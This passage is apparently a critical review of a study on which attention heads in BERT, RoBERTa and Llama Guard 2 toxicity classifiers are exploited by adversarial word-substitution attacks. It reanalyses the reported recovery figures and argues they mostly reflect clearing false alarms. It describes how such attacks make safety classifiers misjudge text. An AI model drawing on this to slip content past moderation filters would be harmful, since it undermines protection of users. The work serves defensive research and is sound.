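Here $L(D)$ is the intact classifier's loss on the texts $D$, and $L(D \mid h \leftarrow 0)$ is its loss with head $h$ set to zero. A head is crucial if $\Delta_h$ is positive on unaltered text, meaning the classifier does worse without it. A head is vulnerable if $\Delta_h$ is negative on the attacked pool. The same head can meet both definitions, and the two versions of the study differ on whether the leading heads do.

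The first version appeared in September 2025. Another was out by 30 May 2026, and in its abstract Furniturewala and Zubiaga still reported distinct heads for the two roles. The revision that adds Llama Guard 2 dates from 27 September 2026.

### Two sets of results

In the September 2025 version, the leading heads were in the first two layers. Zeroing L0H4 reduced accuracy on unaltered Jigsaw comments by 24%, while zeroing L0H2 or L1H3 improved performance on attacked text by 8 to 9%. The paper concluded that no head is both crucial and vulnerable, which would let a defender switch off the vulnerable heads and keep the crucial ones.

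For the revised version, Furniturewala and Zubiaga fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa separately on Jigsaw and ToxiGen, producing four classifiers. They started from the standard public weights and trained for three passes over 50,000 texts. They looked for crucial heads on 10,000 unaltered texts, half of them toxic. To find vulnerable heads, they attacked 7,400 texts per classifier and kept the successful attacks, between 2,415 and 5,116 for each. The intact classifiers labeled at most about 0.2% of these correctly.

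| Classifier | Accuracy on balanced unaltered text | Top crucial head | Change in clean loss | Top vulnerable head | Change in attacked loss | Recovery, one head | Recovery, five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.35% | L9H5 | +0.132 | L9H5 | −0.562 | 50.5 points | 84.9 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.88% | L6H1 | +0.178 | L6H1 | −0.721 | 70.4 points | 76.7 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.40% | L11H2 | +0.020 | L9H5 | −0.069 | 23.6 points | 34.1 points |
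| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 85.98% | L4H1 | +0.011 | L6H1 | −0.174 | 23.5 points | 38.9 points |

Recovery is the rise in accuracy on the attacked pool, whichever way the corrected labels had been wrong.

On Jigsaw, BERT's most crucial head, L9H5, is also its most vulnerable, and the same is true of L6H1 in RoBERTa. Zeroing L6H1 alone lowers RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered comments from 79.88% to 68.30%, and zeroing L9H5 lowers BERT's by 5 points. On ToxiGen, removing the most crucial head lowers accuracy by only about half a point in either model, but L9H5 and L6H1 are again the most vulnerable heads.

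These rankings do not depend on which attacked texts were in the pool. Furniturewala and Zubiaga split each pool at random, ranked the heads on one half and zeroed the top-ranked head on the other. In all four classifiers, accuracy on the second half was within one percentage point of accuracy on the full pool. But the test keeps the model's weights and the attack fixed, so it cannot show whether a second round of fine-tuning would produce the same top head.

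### Why the versions disagree

The revised paper reports coinciding heads but does not discuss the earlier result. Its experiments differ from those of September 2025 in several ways.

| | September 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw training data | 160,000 comments, probably from Wikipedia | 50,000 comments, probably from Civil Comments |
| Unaltered Jigsaw comments | Apparently the natural mix, mostly harmless | 10,000, half toxic |
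| Effect of the attack on Jigsaw | BERT fell from 92.85% to 78.55%, RoBERTa from 93.4% to 46.5% | Succeeded on 67.9% of comments for BERT, 32.6% for RoBERTa |
| Similarity filter | Cosine similarity above 0.95 | None described |

The mix of toxic and harmless comments can explain why L9H5 and L6H1 became crucial. If a share $\pi$ of the texts is toxic, a head's effect on the loss is a weighted average of its effects on the two classes:

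$$\Delta_h(D) = \pi\,\Delta_h^{\text{toxic}} + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_h^{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing a head that pushes comments towards the toxic label raises the loss on toxic comments and slightly lowers it on harmless ones, most of which the classifier already labels correctly with confidence. In a hypothetical case, the loss rises by 0.40 on toxic comments and falls by 0.05 on harmless ones. On a balanced set, the average loss then rises by 0.175, which would make the head a leading crucial head. On a set that is 8% toxic, the average loss falls by 0.014, and the head looks slightly harmful.

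The measured losses in accuracy follow this pattern. Furniturewala and Zubiaga zeroed the top two vulnerable heads in each model and varied the toxic share of the unaltered comments. RoBERTa's loss on Jigsaw rose from 1.67 points when 10% of the comments were toxic to 36.88 points when 90% were. On the natural mix, zeroing the top two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.56 points and BERT's by only 0.17. BERT's score of nearly 93% in the September 2025 version is typical of the natural mix, since the revised version's BERT scores 78% on balanced comments and about 95% on natural ones. The September search would therefore have had little chance of identifying L9H5 or L6H1 as crucial by its effect on accuracy.

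The class mix also helps explain why the same head leads both lists. The attack on Jigsaw started from a sample of 583 toxic and 6,817 harmless comments, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga give the toxic share of the resulting pools as 7.9%. Most of the attacked comments are therefore harmless ones that the classifier now labels toxic. Removing a head that pushes the classifier towards "toxic" will correct many of these errors, but on a balanced set of unaltered comments it makes the classifier miss toxic ones. A head that pushes strongly towards "toxic" would lead both lists even if the attack left its output unchanged, as with head B in the invented classifier.

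This account fits ToxiGen less well. BERT's pool of attacked ToxiGen texts is also mostly harmless, at 11% toxic, but RoBERTa's is about 45% toxic. A simple shift towards one label would correct only one class of errors, whereas zeroing RoBERTa's top two heads raised accuracy on the attacked ToxiGen texts at every proportion of toxic texts tested.

The gains in September 2025 may also have been smaller because there was less accuracy to regain. In the September version, BERT still scored 78.55% on attacked Jigsaw comments. If the search used those comments, no intervention could have gained more than 21.45 points, and a gain of 8 or 9 would have been substantial. In the revised version, every text in the pool had fooled the classifier, so there were nearly 100 points to regain and almost no correct labels to lose.

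None of this explains why L0H4 stood out in 2025. If the reported 24% drop means percentage points, missing every toxic comment would account for only 10 of them, even if a tenth of the comments were toxic. At least 14 points must then have come from harmless comments that the classifier began to flag. Zeroing a head in layer 0 disturbs the input to all eleven later layers, so some of the drop may come from the unnatural value rather than the loss of useful information. But the revised version also used zeroing, and its maps of clean loss for the two Jigsaw models each show a single dominant head, L9H5 in one and L6H1 in the other.

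A balanced test set could hide part of L0H4's effect, because a classifier that flags more comments also catches toxic ones it used to miss. The change in training data could have moved the effect to another head. It is also unclear why L0H2 and L1H3 no longer top the list of vulnerable heads. The filter may have contributed, since it removed the texts that the attack had changed most, and the attacks evidently had different effects in the two versions. On Jigsaw, the attack affected RoBERTa far more than BERT in the September version, but in the revised version it succeeded about twice as often against BERT as against RoBERTa. Separating these causes would require running the new search on the old classifiers or changing one part of the set-up at a time.

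### Single bottlenecks and distributed circuits

Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret the revised results as showing that a Jigsaw classifier routes its decision through one bottleneck head, which the attack exploits, while a ToxiGen classifier uses a distributed circuit. They later use this contrast to explain why different defences work best on the two datasets.

The contrast has some support on unaltered text, where the top Jigsaw heads change the loss by 0.132 and 0.178, compared with 0.020 and 0.011 for the top ToxiGen heads. But the small changes for ToxiGen do not show that classification depends on many heads. ToxiGen classifiers might instead have a few interchangeable heads, or their feed-forward networks might contribute more to classification. Zeroing heads in groups would help distinguish these possibilities.

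The contrast is weaker for attacked text. The next table shows how accuracy changed as Furniturewala and Zubiaga zeroed more of the top vulnerable heads, measured on the half of the attacked pool that they did not use to rank the heads. The last column is the one-head accuracy divided by the five-head accuracy.

| Classifier | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Five heads | One head as a share of five |
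|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 50.90% | 65.74% | 76.60% | 84.68% | 60% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 71.61% | 75.08% | 76.90% | 76.99% | 93% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 23.10% | 23.96% | 24.51% | 33.42% | 69% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 24.02% | 31.98% | 35.99% | 39.72% | 60% |

Only RoBERTa on Jigsaw behaves as though a single head were responsible for its errors. BERT on Jigsaw gains another 34 points from suppressing four more heads, and by this measure its vulnerability is slightly less concentrated than that of BERT on ToxiGen. The main difference between the datasets is that suppression, whether of one head or five, corrects a far larger share of the errors on Jigsaw.

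BERT's five most vulnerable heads on ToxiGen are L9H5, L11H3, L11H4, L10H3 and L10H11, all in the last three of the twelve layers. RoBERTa's are L6H1, L4H10, L5H1, L10H6 and L0H7, spread from the first layer to the eleventh. These lists also conflict with Furniturewala and Zubiaga's statement that on ToxiGen the attack hijacks a separate circuit in the early layers.

### Llama Guard 2

Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, Llama Guard 2 is a decoder, a model built to generate text, and it classifies by producing the word "safe" or "unsafe". It has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga searched its heads only on ToxiGen because its safety categories do not match Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

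The intact model classified 69.2% of 500 unaltered statements correctly, half of which were toxic. The most crucial head was L13H18. Zeroing it raised the loss by 0.191 and lowered accuracy by 4 points, or 20 fewer correct classifications. All ten of the most crucial heads were in layers 7 to 14. The order of the lower ranks means little with so small a sample. For example, zeroing the sixth-ranked head raised the loss by 0.089, but the model classified two more statements correctly.

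The most vulnerable head was L1H29, in the second layer of Llama Guard 2. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested each head on 1,000 statements from successful attacks. Zeroing L1H29 lowered the loss by 2.759 and raised accuracy on these statements from 3.3% to 40.6%. No head in BERT or RoBERTa changed the loss by nearly as much.

L1H29 stands out more by loss than by accuracy. Zeroing L0H29, second on the list, lowered the loss by only 0.565 but recovered 33.0 points of accuracy. Zeroing L12H22 recovered 28.8 points, and zeroing L0H31 recovered 27.5. These recoveries overlap almost completely. Zeroing the top five heads together brought accuracy to 43.5%, only 2.9 points more than zeroing L1H29 alone, and adding the third head to the first two lowered it from 41.3% to 38.2%. The attack may work through these heads in sequence, so that zeroing any one of them interrupts it. Many of the verdicts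 may also have been only narrowly wrong after the attack, so that various disturbances were enough to correct them.

Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how suppression affects ordinary text. The paper's abstract mentions Llama Guard 2's recovery in the same sentence as a drop in clean accuracy of at most 0.6 points, but that figure comes from the smaller models. Furniturewala and Zubiaga say in their limitations that they have not yet measured the drop for Llama Guard 2. Their search for crucial heads gives a partial answer. It zeroed each head separately, and L1H29 was not among the ten that most raised the loss on unaltered statements. The tenth raised it by 0.080, so zeroing L1H29 alone raised it by no more than that, which makes general damage to the model unlikely. There is no such limit for the five heads together.

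None of Llama Guard 2's top ten crucial heads is among its top ten vulnerable heads. Furniturewala and Zubiaga take this as evidence that the model keeps its ordinary processing fully separate from the features that the attack exploits. But two lists of ten drawn at random from 1,024 heads would have no head in common about 91% of the time. The layers offer somewhat better evidence, since five of the ten vulnerable heads are in layers 0 and 1, which contain none of the top crucial heads. But four others are in layers 12 to 14, within the range of the crucial heads, and the last is in layer 31. An appendix to the paper mentions a run of Llama Guard 2 on Jigsaw in which the separation was absent. If so, the separation depends on the data as well as the model.

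### Whether the architecture fixes the bottleneck

L9H5 is the most vulnerable head in both BERT classifiers, and L6H1 is the most vulnerable in both RoBERTa classifiers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the bottleneck is a property of the architecture. The matches are unlikely to be luck, because two heads picked at random from 144 would be the same only one time in 144, and both models had a match.

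The architecture is a poor explanation, however, because BERT and RoBERTa share it, and a bottleneck fixed by the architecture should be in the same layer in both. The architecture also cannot determine a head's number within its layer. The outputs of the heads are added together, so swapping heads 5 and 6, with all their weights, would not change what the network computes. The numbering is due to chance, through the random weights at the start of pre-training.

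The two BERT classifiers started from the same pretrained weights. Pre-training may have given L9H5 an unusually strong influence on the summary token, which fine-tuning on either dataset then used. RoBERTa's results suggest that fine-tuning can use the same head differently on different datasets. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga zeroed the top two heads in each RoBERTa classifier, the Jigsaw model labelled fewer comments toxic, whereas the ToxiGen model leaned towards labelling more of them toxic. They conclude that L6H1 detects toxicity in the first model and carries a bias towards "non-toxic" in the second. But the second head they zeroed was different in each model, so the opposite effects may not be due to L6H1 alone.

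Furniturewala and Zubiaga fine-tuned each model once per dataset, but research on BERT suggests that the important heads would change somewhat from one run to the next. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base five times on each of nine language tasks, changing only the random starting values of the output layer. After each run, they removed the least important heads and feed-forward networks for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance, then compared which heads had survived. Agreement between runs, measured with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 depending on the task.

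Prasanna and colleagues found that the agreement was weak because most heads had low importance scores, so many could have been removed with about equal success. The crucial heads on ToxiGen also have small effects, the largest being 0.020 and 0.011, and a second run could easily rank other heads first. L6H1 on Jigsaw has a much larger effect, with a drop of more than 11 points when it is removed, so it might well keep its place across runs.

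The September 2025 version comes closest to repeating the experiment because it used the same two kinds of model, but it identified different heads. Either its different data and methods obscured L9H5 and L6H1, or another round of fine-tuning was enough to move the bottleneck. If fine-tuning moved it, even the weaker claim that the pretrained weights determine the bottleneck would be false.

Pre-training from different random weights should change more. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each from different starting weights. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of every other copy that had the most similar attention pattern. In an 8-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and deeper models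 were less stable than shallow ones. L6H1 is in the middle of RoBERTa. However, these figures don't show how far the bottleneck in BERT would move, because the study used decoders rather than encoders like BERT, and two heads with different attention patterns may still have the same effect on a verdict.

The most important heads can even change within a single training run. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks how language models learn to match a verb to its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". A model with about a billion parameters got 99.0% of the test pairs right after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end of training, after 143,000 steps. Two heads controlled this behaviour early in training, but a different head controlled it by the end. Many of the neurons that detect whether the subject is singular or plural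 stayed the same throughout, but their information came to pass through the new head.

A weaker form of the architectural claim could still be true. Perhaps every BERT fine-tuned on Jigsaw develops one dominant head that pushes the output towards "toxic", but in a different place each time. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), a study of language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, reports that the overall algorithm for a task often stayed the same while the components that carried it out changed.

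Researchers could test this without training a new BERT. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 versions of BERT-base, pretrained from different random weights and with the training examples in different orders. Researchers could fine-tune each version several times on Jigsaw and on ToxiGen, attack the resulting classifiers and rank their heads. If the top head stayed the same across fine-tuning seeds but differed between the 25 versions, the pretrained weights would determine its location. If every version had one head far ahead of the others, usually at a similar depth, that would be evidence that the architecture creates a bottleneck. If the top head changed from one fine-tuning run to the next, a list of vulnerable heads would apply only to the exact model tested.

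### Whether the bottleneck moves earlier in larger models

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also compare the depth of the top vulnerable head across models. They put it at 75% of the way through BERT (layer 9 of 12), 50% through RoBERTa (layer 6 of 12) and 3% through Llama Guard 2 (layer 1 of 32). They suggest that the exploitable circuit moves towards the input as models scale. They propose that larger models form high-level representations earlier, so the very first layers are left to handle the superficial features that the attack exploits.

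Two of these three data points come from models of the same depth and nearly the same size. RoBERTa has 125 million parameters to BERT's 110 million because its vocabulary has 20,000 more pieces, which add about 15 million parameters at 768 each. Scale therefore doesn't explain the top head's move from layer 9 to layer 6. If anything, the move shows how much the top head's position can vary between two models with identically structured layers.

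That leaves only the comparison between the two small encoders and Llama Guard 2, which differ in much more than size. Llama Guard 2 reads text in one direction only and generates its answer as a word. Meta trained it on its own safety categories, whereas Furniturewala and Zubiaga fine-tuned the small models on ToxiGen's labels. Llama Guard 2's depth figure also depends entirely on which head comes first. L12H22, which is more than a third of the way through the model, recovers 28.8 points by itself.

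*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence that safety classifiers rely on superficial features. Models that screen chatbot inputs and outputs were often found to depend too heavily on particular keywords. This fits the proposed explanation, but a model could detect keywords in the first layer and act on them in a much later one.

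The design of the attention heads is another possible cause. In BERT and RoBERTa, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Llama Guard 2 derives from Llama 3, which uses grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three models of each design by removing heads one at a time and recording the damage. One task was to name the person who receives an object, as in Li and Janson's sentence about Mary, John and the apple. In the Pythia models, whose heads don't share keys and values, the most important head was in layer 8 of 12, layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 32 as size increased, which is around the middle of the network or a little beyond. In the Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, it was in the last of 24 layers in the smallest model and in the first layer of the two larger ones.

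Venkatesh argues that attention design predicts the layout of these circuits better than size does. He acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and recipe, and he scored each head for this task on only 20 sentences. His Qwen2.5 results offer some support for an effect of size, since all three models share the same attention design but the top head is in the first layer only in the larger two. But his study concerns heads that matter on ordinary text. In Llama Guard 2, those heads are in the middle layers and only the vulnerable heads cluster near the input, so neither of his patterns applies directly to it.

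Grouped-query attention may still have affected the list of vulnerable heads. In Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter design, every four consecutive heads share their keys and values. L1H28 and L1H29 belong to one such group, and L0H29 and L0H31 to another, so four of the five vulnerable heads in the first two layers share keys and values with another vulnerable head. Zeroing whole groups would show whether there are five separate weak points or only about three.

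A proper test of the depth claim would keep the design and training data fixed and vary only the model's size. The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to several billion parameters, come close. Researchers could fine-tune each size on ToxiGen with several seeds and apply the same attack. If the top vulnerable head moved towards the input by more than it varied between seeds of the same size, scale would be a reasonable explanation.

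## What the recovered accuracy consists of

Furniturewala and Zubiaga report in the abstract of their revised paper that zeroing a single head recovers up to 70.4 points of accuracy on attacked text and lowers accuracy on clean text by at most 0.6 points. These two numbers come from different experiments. The 70.4 is for RoBERTa on Jigsaw with only L6H1 zeroed. The 0.6 is for the same classifier with both L6H1 and L5H2 zeroed, on unaltered comments in their natural mix, of which 7.9% are toxic. On a balanced set, zeroing L6H1 alone lowered accuracy by 11.58 points. The 0.6-point limit also holds only on Jigsaw. With two heads zeroed, the ToxiGen classifiers lost 0.97 points (BERT) and 0.72 points (RoBERTa).

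The result still looks good at first when the numbers are paired properly. With two attention heads turned off, RoBERTa labels 75% of its attacked Jigsaw comments correctly, up from almost none, and loses 0.56 points on ordinary comments. Whether a moderator should want this trade depends on which comments make up the 75%.

### Why the baseline is near zero

The intact classifiers score between 0.06% and 0.21% on their attacked pools because each pool contains only texts that its classifier got wrong. On Jigsaw, the attack on RoBERTa succeeded on 32.6% of the 7,400 texts, so the classifier was still right on about two-thirds of them.

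With only two labels, almost any change to the classifier will look like an improvement on such a pool. A program that reversed every prediction of the intact RoBERTa would score nearly 100% on the attacked comments and about 6% on ordinary ones. A second classifier that makes just as many mistakes, but on different texts, would also seem to recover part of the pool. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes a related problem in which test sets filtered to be hard for a chosen model can be unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained weights, which distorts comparisons.

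Altered texts are also fairly specific to the model they were made for. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which introduced the attack that Furniturewala and Zubiaga's method extends, found that altered texts transferred less well between models in text classification than in judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020), texts altered to fool BERT models transferred slightly worse than texts altered to fool other kinds of model. So a second BERT fine-tuned on the same data, with all its heads on, might correctly label a fair part of the first one's attacked pool. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's paper doesn't include this comparison, which would be the natural baseline in place of zero.

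The model probably misclassified some of the texts before anyone altered them. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million attacks on text classifiers, includes only attacks on texts that the model had first labelled correctly. Furniturewala and Zubiaga seem not to have applied this restriction. Llama Guard 2 was right on 69.2% of unaltered ToxiGen statements, yet the attack was counted as successful on 1,609 of 2,000, or 80.45%. An attack can succeed only on a statement the model first classified correctly, and there should have been about 1,384 of those. The model must therefore have misclassified the other 225 or so before they were altered. The 69.2% comes from a sample of 500, but sampling error is too small to explain the difference.

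### Recovery on toxic and harmless texts

The revised paper gives recovery for each pool as a whole, without separating toxic texts that the classifier missed from harmless texts that it wrongly flagged. Both figures can be calculated from an experiment in the appendix. Furniturewala and Zubiaga zeroed the top two vulnerable heads of each classifier and measured recovery on five sets of roughly 600 to 2,000 attacked texts, in which the toxic share was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

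Let $a$ be the recovery among toxic texts, $b$ the recovery among harmless ones, and $r$ the toxic share. Then

$$R(r) = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

For BERT on Jigsaw, recovery was 66.51 points at 10% toxic and 7.28 points at 90%:

$$0.1a + 0.9b = 66.51, \qquad 0.9a + 0.1b = 7.28$$

The solution is $a \approx -0.1$ and $b \approx 73.9$. This calculation did not use the three middle sets, so we can use them to test the formula. It predicts 51.7, 36.9 and 22.1 points for them, and the paper reports 51.31, 36.38 and 22.31.

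The same calculation for all four classifiers gives the following. None of these figures by class is in the paper.

| Classifier, two heads off | Recovery on toxic texts | Recovery on harmless texts | Largest error at 30%, 50% or 70% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | −0.1 points | 73.9 points | 0.5 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0.3 points | 96.7 points | 0.4 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 13.5 points | 33.7 points | 0.4 points |
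| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 39.7 points | 25.9 points | 0.4 points |

On Jigsaw, almost all of the recovered accuracy comes from harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic. Suppression corrects the labels of nearly all of these comments for RoBERTa and about three-quarters for BERT. It corrects almost none of the labels of toxic comments that got past the classifier.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga explain the falling recovery on Jigsaw by noting that fewer harmless examples remain to be recovered at high toxic ratios. But they don't apply this explanation to the headline number, which readers will naturally take to mean that the classifier now catches abuse it used to miss.

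People who attack toxicity classifiers mostly want to get abuse past the filter. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) defines its attack as one that makes toxic text look benign. For the abuse datasets in TCAB, Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments because they considered attempts to make benign text look toxic less likely. They mention that someone might still trick another user into posting text that triggers the filter, to get that user banned. Protection against such tricks has some value, since wrongly removing a comment harms its author, but these attacks are rarer, and on Jigsaw the defence gives no added protection against the common kind.

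Some of the missed toxic comments surely stopped being toxic when the attack changed their words. For TCAB, five workers rated each altered text in a sample, and by their median rating 81.3% of the altered Civil Comments were still toxic. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) had people check texts from 25 versions of attacks on toxicity classifiers and found 88.5% of the raw output still toxic. In one text that lost its toxicity, "incompetent idiots" running a city had become "capable geeks". A classifier that labels that sentence non-toxic is right, even if the stored label is toxic. These studies used other attacks, so the shares may differ for PGD BERT-Attack. Even if a fifth of the comments had lost their toxicity, though, a defence that worked would still have about four-fifths to catch.

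### How many toxic comments were in the pools

The estimates by class also allow a correction to the reported make-up of the pools. The appendix appears to give the toxic share as 7.9% for Jigsaw and 11% for BERT on ToxiGen, but neither figure is consistent with the paper's other numbers. The ToxiGen sample was about half toxic, so it had only about 3,700 harmless statements. BERT's pool has 5,116 statements, so at least 28% of them must be toxic.

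Working backwards from accuracy gives better estimates of how toxic each pool is. With two heads turned off, BERT scored 65.74% on the half of its Jigsaw pool that Furniturewala and Zubiaga had not used for ranking heads. Given the recovery rates above, that score implies a pool that is about 11% toxic. The same calculation gives about 22% for RoBERTa on Jigsaw, 48% for BERT on ToxiGen and 44% for RoBERTa on ToxiGen. The last agrees with the paper's figure of roughly 45%, and the 11% in the appendix may refer to BERT's Jigsaw pool.

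RoBERTa's Jigsaw pool contained roughly 1,870 harmless comments and 540 toxic ones. Zeroing two heads corrected about 1,810 of the harmless comments and one or two of the toxic ones.

BERT's ToxiGen pool is split about evenly between toxic and harmless statements, so an unbalanced pool cannot explain the recovery there. On Jigsaw, the imbalance matters a great deal. Any subset of attacked comments that is mostly harmless will show a high recovery, even if the comments were chosen because they are about a particular demographic group.

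### The cost on ordinary comments

The appendix gives the accuracy loss on unaltered texts at the same five toxic shares, using 2,000 texts per share and three random seeds, so the same equations apply. For BERT on Jigsaw, the loss rises from 0.88 points at 10% toxic to 18.63 at 90%. Solving the equations gives a loss of about 21 points on toxic comments and a gain of 1.3 points on harmless ones. For RoBERTa, the loss on toxic comments is about 41 points and the gain on harmless ones is 2.7.

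To see how bad a 41-point loss is, one needs to know how many toxic comments the intact classifier caught. The paper doesn't report toxic recall for these models, but two of its accuracy figures determine it. RoBERTa scored 79.88% on the balanced test set and 94.45% on the natural mix. If $T$ is its toxic recall and $S$ the share of harmless comments that it leaves alone, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(T + S) = 79.88, \qquad 0.079\,T + 0.921\,S = 94.45$$

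which gives $T \approx 62.6$ and $S \approx 97.2$. The same equations put BERT's toxic recall at about 58.7%. Zeroing two heads would therefore cut toxic recall from 59% to 38% in BERT and from 63% to 21% in RoBERTa.

The next table converts these estimates into counts for 10,000 comments in the natural mix, rounded to the nearest ten. The accuracies come from the paper, except in the last row.

| Classifier | Toxic comments caught (of 790) | Harmless comments flagged (of 9,210) | Accuracy |
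|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, intact | 460 | 190 | 94.88% |
| BERT, two heads off | 300 | 60 | 94.71% |
| RoBERTa, intact | 490 | 260 | 94.45% |
| RoBERTa, two heads off | 170 | 10 | 93.89% |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 92.10% |

RoBERTa flags about 750 of 10,000 comments when intact and about 180 with the two heads off. Turning the heads off loses 320 correct detections but avoids 250 false alarms, so accuracy hardly changes. If the toxic share fell below about 6%, suppression would raise clean accuracy, even though the classifier would miss nearly four in five toxic comments.

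These estimates combine results from different test sets and are approximate. They reproduce the paper's accuracies to within 0.3 points, which is close enough to support the conclusion that the drop in clean accuracy on Jigsaw is small (0.6 points) because toxic comments are rare.

The Jigsaw pools also contain toxic comments that the classifiers had missed before any attack. Of the 583 toxic comments in the sample, the intact BERT would have caught about 340, but its pool contains about 550, so at least 200 of those had passed as non-toxic before any word changed. For RoBERTa the number is at least 175. If RoBERTa's pool contains every text it first misread, including false alarms, these texts make up about 17% of it. On ToxiGen, where the classifiers initially make more mistakes, the share could be as high as a quarter. Correcting one of these texts may be useful, but it does not undo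 an attack.

### A classifier that never flags anything

The last row of the table shows a program that labels every comment non-toxic, which is a baseline worth taking seriously. It needs no attention heads, training or search, and it scores 92.1% on unaltered Jigsaw comments, 2.8 percentage points below BERT and 2.4 below RoBERTa.

On the attacked pools it does remarkably well. Only 583 of the 7,400 sampled comments were toxic, so at most 583 of the 5,026 in BERT's pool can be. The program would get at least

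$$\frac{5026 - 583}{5026} = 88.4\%$$

of them right. On RoBERTa's pool of 2,415 it would get at least 75.9%. On the held-out halves of the pools, BERT with two heads off scored 65.74% and with five off 84.68%, below the program that does nothing. RoBERTa levelled off at about 77%. Its pool is about 78% harmless, so the gains probably stopped because there were almost no harmless comments left to clear.

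Llama Guard 2 is a real model that behaves somewhat like this program on Jigsaw. It recognizes about 6.5% of toxic Jigsaw comments, and in the test of whether attacks carry over it labelled 88.3% of the comments altered to fool BERT correctly. By the measure in the headline, a model nearly blind to ordinary rudeness would count as a better defence than switching off BERT's two most vulnerable heads. (The mix of comments in that test seems to have differed a little from the pool, so the two scores are not exactly comparable.)

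On a balanced attacked set, a program that always answers "non-toxic" scores 50%. Turning off two heads raised accuracy on balanced attacked Jigsaw comments by 36.38 points for BERT and 48.56 for RoBERTa, from a baseline of practically zero. On ToxiGen, the gains were 23.92 and 32.67 points. All four results are below 50%. This comparison is harsh, because the comments were selected for being ones the classifier got wrong, not ones a constant answer would get wrong, but it does show that a rise from zero establishes little.

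### What is different about ToxiGen

The gains on ToxiGen were smaller, and the two models differed in which class improved more. With two heads turned off, BERT corrected 13.5% of the toxic statements and 33.7% of the harmless ones, while RoBERTa corrected 39.7% of the toxic statements and 25.9% of the harmless ones.

Moving the threshold cannot do this, because it corrects errors in only one class. Zeroing the heads must have raised the logits of some texts and lowered those of others. Accuracy on clean text also changes only modestly in both classes. BERT loses about 2 points of toxic recall and gains 1 point on harmless statements. RoBERTa gains about 1.5 points of toxic recall and loses 2.8 on harmless statements. These results make a better case that the defence helps against abuse than the 70.4 points on Jigsaw do.

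However, this could happen even if the attack does not work through these heads. An attack may leave many texts only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, because moving them further is not needed for misclassification. *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Waghela, Sen and Rakshit, 2024) describes the attack used here, which can stop once it reaches a set level of misclassification. If many texts are left close to the boundary, any disturbance would move some of them, in both classes, back to the correct side.

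A simple model shows that random noise with a slight average shift towards one class could produce the recovery in both classes. Suppose that every attacked statement's logit lies the same distance $m$ on the wrong side of zero, and that zeroing two heads shifts each logit by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. For BERT, a standard deviation of $1.3m$ and an average shift of $0.45m$ towards "non-toxic" would correct 13.5% of the toxic statements and 33.7% of the harmless ones. For RoBERTa, a standard deviation of $2.2m$ and an average shift of $0.43m$ towards "toxic" would correct 39.7% of the toxic statements and 25.9% of the harmless ones. Two free parameters can always fit two results, so the match is not evidence that the model is true.

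Another result in the paper suggests the same thing. Zeroing L9H5 in BERT's ToxiGen classifier corrected nearly a quarter of the attacked statements but lowered the average loss by only 0.069. When a text goes from confidently wrong to right, its loss falls by much more than that. Either many statements were close to the decision boundary, or the loss fell on some and rose on others. The attacked texts' logits would show which, but neither version of the paper reports how far past zero they are.

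### Detectors of the toxic class

Furniturewala and Zubiaga proposed that the top heads are "selective toxic-class detectors", which contribute almost exclusively to toxic verdicts, to explain why suppressing them lowers clean accuracy much more on balanced Jigsaw comments than on the natural mix. If so, the loss should grow with the share of toxic comments. It did in three of the four classifiers, which they take as confirmation, but it shrank in the fourth, RoBERTa on ToxiGen.

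Their explanation for the loss of accuracy on clean comments is sound, and it undercuts the claim that suppression sacrifices little. If L6H1 is how RoBERTa recognizes toxic Jigsaw comments, switching it off removes a good part of the ability the classifier was built for. Accuracy on harmless comments recovers because the classifier now labels comments toxic much less often.

The experiment doesn't establish that the heads detect anything, because a head that only adds a constant to the logit, like head B in the invented classifier but towards "toxic", could produce the same pattern. Removing it would change only the labels of comments just above the threshold, and most comments above the threshold are toxic, so the loss of clean accuracy would still rise with the toxic share. Comparing a head's contribution to the logit on toxic and harmless comments would help tell the two apart, since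 a detector's contribution should be larger on toxic ones. If the contributions are about the same, the head works as an offset, and replacing its output with the average would leave most labels unchanged.

### Controls for the recovery

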